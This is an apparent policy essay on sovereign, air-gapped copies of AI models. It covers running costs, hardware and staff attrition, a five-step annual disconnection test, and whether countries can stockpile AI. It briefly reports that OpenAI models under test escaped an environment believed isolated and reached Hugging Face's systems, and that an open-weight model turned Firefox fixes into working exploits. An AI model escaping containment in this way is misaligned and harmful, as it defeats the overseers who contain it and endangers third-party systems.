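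In a July letter to the US government, an association of smaller technology companies proposed a sensible distinction. It accepted stricter rules for models that a foreign adversary operates or can reach remotely, but not for public weights hosted domestically with no such connection. An air-gapped ministry would avoid the stricter rules under this proposal, but it would be unwise to count on that. A ministry can hedge by storing one Chinese model and one from an allied country.

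### What else wears out

Software becomes more dangerous when it stops receiving fixes, because attackers can use each new security fix to find the flaw in unpatched copies. AI has made this cheap. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, had turned fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 each. An air gap keeps most attackers away from an unpatched machine, but an insider or an infected drive can still reach it, so a site that has lost its vendor should bring in fewer files and check them more strictly. Staff can patch the open-source components themselves if they know how to rebuild them.

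Operators seldom publish how often their accelerators fail. If 5 per cent fail each year, a site with 64 of them loses about three a year, and a spare server with eight covers the losses for roughly two and a half years. After that, the model still runs, but it gets slower and serves fewer people, and managers have to decide who loses access. The 5 per cent rate is an assumption, so a buyer should ask the hardware supplier for the real one before ordering spares.

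Expertise also declines as staff leave. If a fifth of the operators resign each year, only about half of the original team remains after three years. The original team may be the only people in the country who have ever reinstalled the system, and the vendor's training courses will have stopped. A customer can slow the loss of expertise by having new staff carry out rare procedures while someone experienced watches, and by choosing a platform similar enough to common ones that it can hire operators from outside.

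The copy's knowledge also becomes outdated. Connecting it to current documents, as Grogan recommends, works well for a changed tax rate or a new minister. It works less well for a programming language that has changed, because the model may keep writing code the old way even when given the new manual. A customer with readable weights can correct some of this with fine-tuning, but one with encrypted weights generally can't unless the vendor has approved the tuning software in advance.

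### What a site costs to run

Moonshot recommends 64 accelerators for serving Kimi K3, and a closed model of similar size would need a comparable number. A site might therefore have 64, plus a spare server with eight more.

Two published estimates give a range for hardware prices. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of 100,000 accelerators costs $3–5 billion and draws 130–180 megawatts, or $30,000–50,000 and 1.3–1.8 kilowatts per accelerator. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, estimates that three million Blackwell-class chips in reasonably secure data centres would cost $275–300 billion and draw 5–6 gigawatts, or about $92,000–100,000 and 1.7–2 kilowatts per chip. The electricity price and salaries below are assumptions.

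| Item | Basis | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators and their housing | 72 at $30,000–100,000 each, replaced after four years | $0.54–1.8 million |
| Electricity | 94–144 kilowatts all year at $0.20 per kilowatt-hour | $0.16–0.25 million |
| Operators | Six people at $150,000 each | $0.9 million |
| Total before licence and support | | $1.6–3.0 million |

Both hardware estimates are for very large purchases, so a ministry buying nine servers could pay more per server. The table omits the vendor's fee because vendors such as Google quote it individually to each customer. Security could easily cost more than everything in the table. If a vendor required the two dozen security staff in RAND's third security level, employing them at the same salary would add $3.6 million a year, though a defence ministry may already employ most of them.

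An open-weight model needs the same machines and operators, so a closed copy's only extra costs are the licence and added security. Suppose these come to $2 million a year, the chance of a long cutoff is 5 per cent a year, and the copy would then stay ahead of open models for four months. The customer is paying $2 million a year for an expected 0.2 months of lead, or $10 million per month of lead. Hardly anyone should buy custody of a closed model on those terms purely as insurance. It makes much more sense for an agency that uses the closed model every day and has to keep it off the internet anyway, because it would buy the copy even without the protection against a cutoff.

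### A disconnection test

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that organisations with security-critical work regularly test the switch from a hosted model to an open one at home. A site with its own copy of a closed model should test more than that, since the copy can fail in several ways that nobody notices while the vendor is still helping. Staff could do the whole exercise once a year, using only what is already in the building. First, they should run their usual set of test questions and record the scores and response times.

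1. **Cut every link for 30 days.** Staff unplug all outside connections, including the ones for remote monitoring and for setting the machines' clocks, and the vendor's people stay away. They restart the whole system on the first day and again near the end. An obvious failure is a model that won't load because it is waiting for a key. More often the model runs but nobody can reach it, because logins have expired or the machines' clocks have drifted apart and they reject each other's certificates. A fault can also go unreported because the alert was set up to go to the vendor.

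2. **Move the clock past every expiry date.** Staff do this on a separate test copy, because a false date can corrupt logs and scheduled jobs on the live system. They go past the licence, the certificates and the end of the contract one at a time, restarting after each. Failure may be a plain refusal to start, or a model that still answers on a system that administrators can no longer manage. If the weights are encrypted, the test copy needs its own permission from the key device, which the contract should provide for. A vendor's reluctance to allow this step is itself a reason to suspect a timer.

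3. **Restore from backup.** Staff wipe a spare server and rebuild it from the drives in the safe. The installation may stop to download a missing package from the internet, or the files may be intact but encrypted with a key that only the old machine's chips hold. A restored model that scores clearly lower on the test questions has also failed, most likely because someone saved an older version or the wrong settings.

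4. **Replace a failed server.** Someone switches off a working server without warning the operators, who have to bring in the spare. If the key device doesn't recognise the new processors, the spare is useless in a cutoff, however many of them the customer has bought. A model spread over several servers may stop altogether when one goes down. The operators should time the repair, since a job that takes an afternoon with the vendor on the telephone can take a week without.

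5. **Switch to the fallback model.** For a week, real users do their real work on the open-weight model. Some applications will break because the answers arrive in a slightly different format. Others will work but run too slowly, or cut off long documents. The failure hardest to spot is that people quietly stop using the system and do the work by hand, so managers should look at usage as well as complaints.

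The fifth step also gives the customer its own value for L − D. If staff put the same questions to each important new open-weight model, they will see when one overtakes the closed copy on their work, which they can't learn from any public index. With 300 questions and scores around 80 per cent, a gap of less than about six percentage points could easily be chance.

Finding that a site fails a step of the test is useful if the vendor can still fix the problem. The contract should therefore require the vendor to correct any failure found in the test, and the customer should withhold part of the yearly fee until the vendor does so.

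### Can a country stockpile AI?

Leicht argues that "you can't stockpile AI capability", while Woodward and Rogoyski advise countries to keep lawfully obtained weights and the capacity to run them for users. The two positions differ less than they seem to. Leicht is writing about exporters who ration computing power to a whole economy, as oil producers ration oil. A country can't store answers in a good year to use in a bad one. Woodward and Rogoyski are writing about open-weight models as a fallback for government and critical infrastructure. Leicht also wants secure domestic systems for national security.

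They differ more on how much an older model is worth. Leicht expects competition to become so tight that small differences in AI decide which firms and armies win, much as trading firms already spend large sums to gain microseconds. In *The Moonshot*, written just after Fable 5 went offline in June, he concludes that if frontier AI is decisive and Washington is unreliable, a country needs its own frontier developer, and "anything else is sovereignty theatre". He estimates that this would cost a coalition of countries about $500 billion over four years, and admits that some readers will take the plan as proof that it could never work.

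The evidence so far favours the cheaper option for most purposes. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that the open models of summer 2026 can do many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue. In July, OpenAI models under test broke out of what OpenAI believed was an isolated environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open models. Hugging Face used an open model, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. One incident doesn't establish that a trailing model will usually be enough against a stronger one, and Leicht's worry is most convincing in cybersecurity, where the attacker may have a newer model than the defender.

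Stored weights lose value over time, so the customer has to keep adding newer models to the reserve. With open weights, this takes only a few terabytes of disk space and some weeks of testing for each model worth keeping. With closed weights, each update needs the vendor's agreement and perhaps a licence from its government, and a cutoff stops these updates just when the customer starts to depend on the reserve. A closed copy would have lost almost no value in an 18-day cutoff like the one in June. In a two-year cutoff, it would fall behind open-weight models long before the end, and the customer would be relying on its machines and trained staff to run one of those instead.
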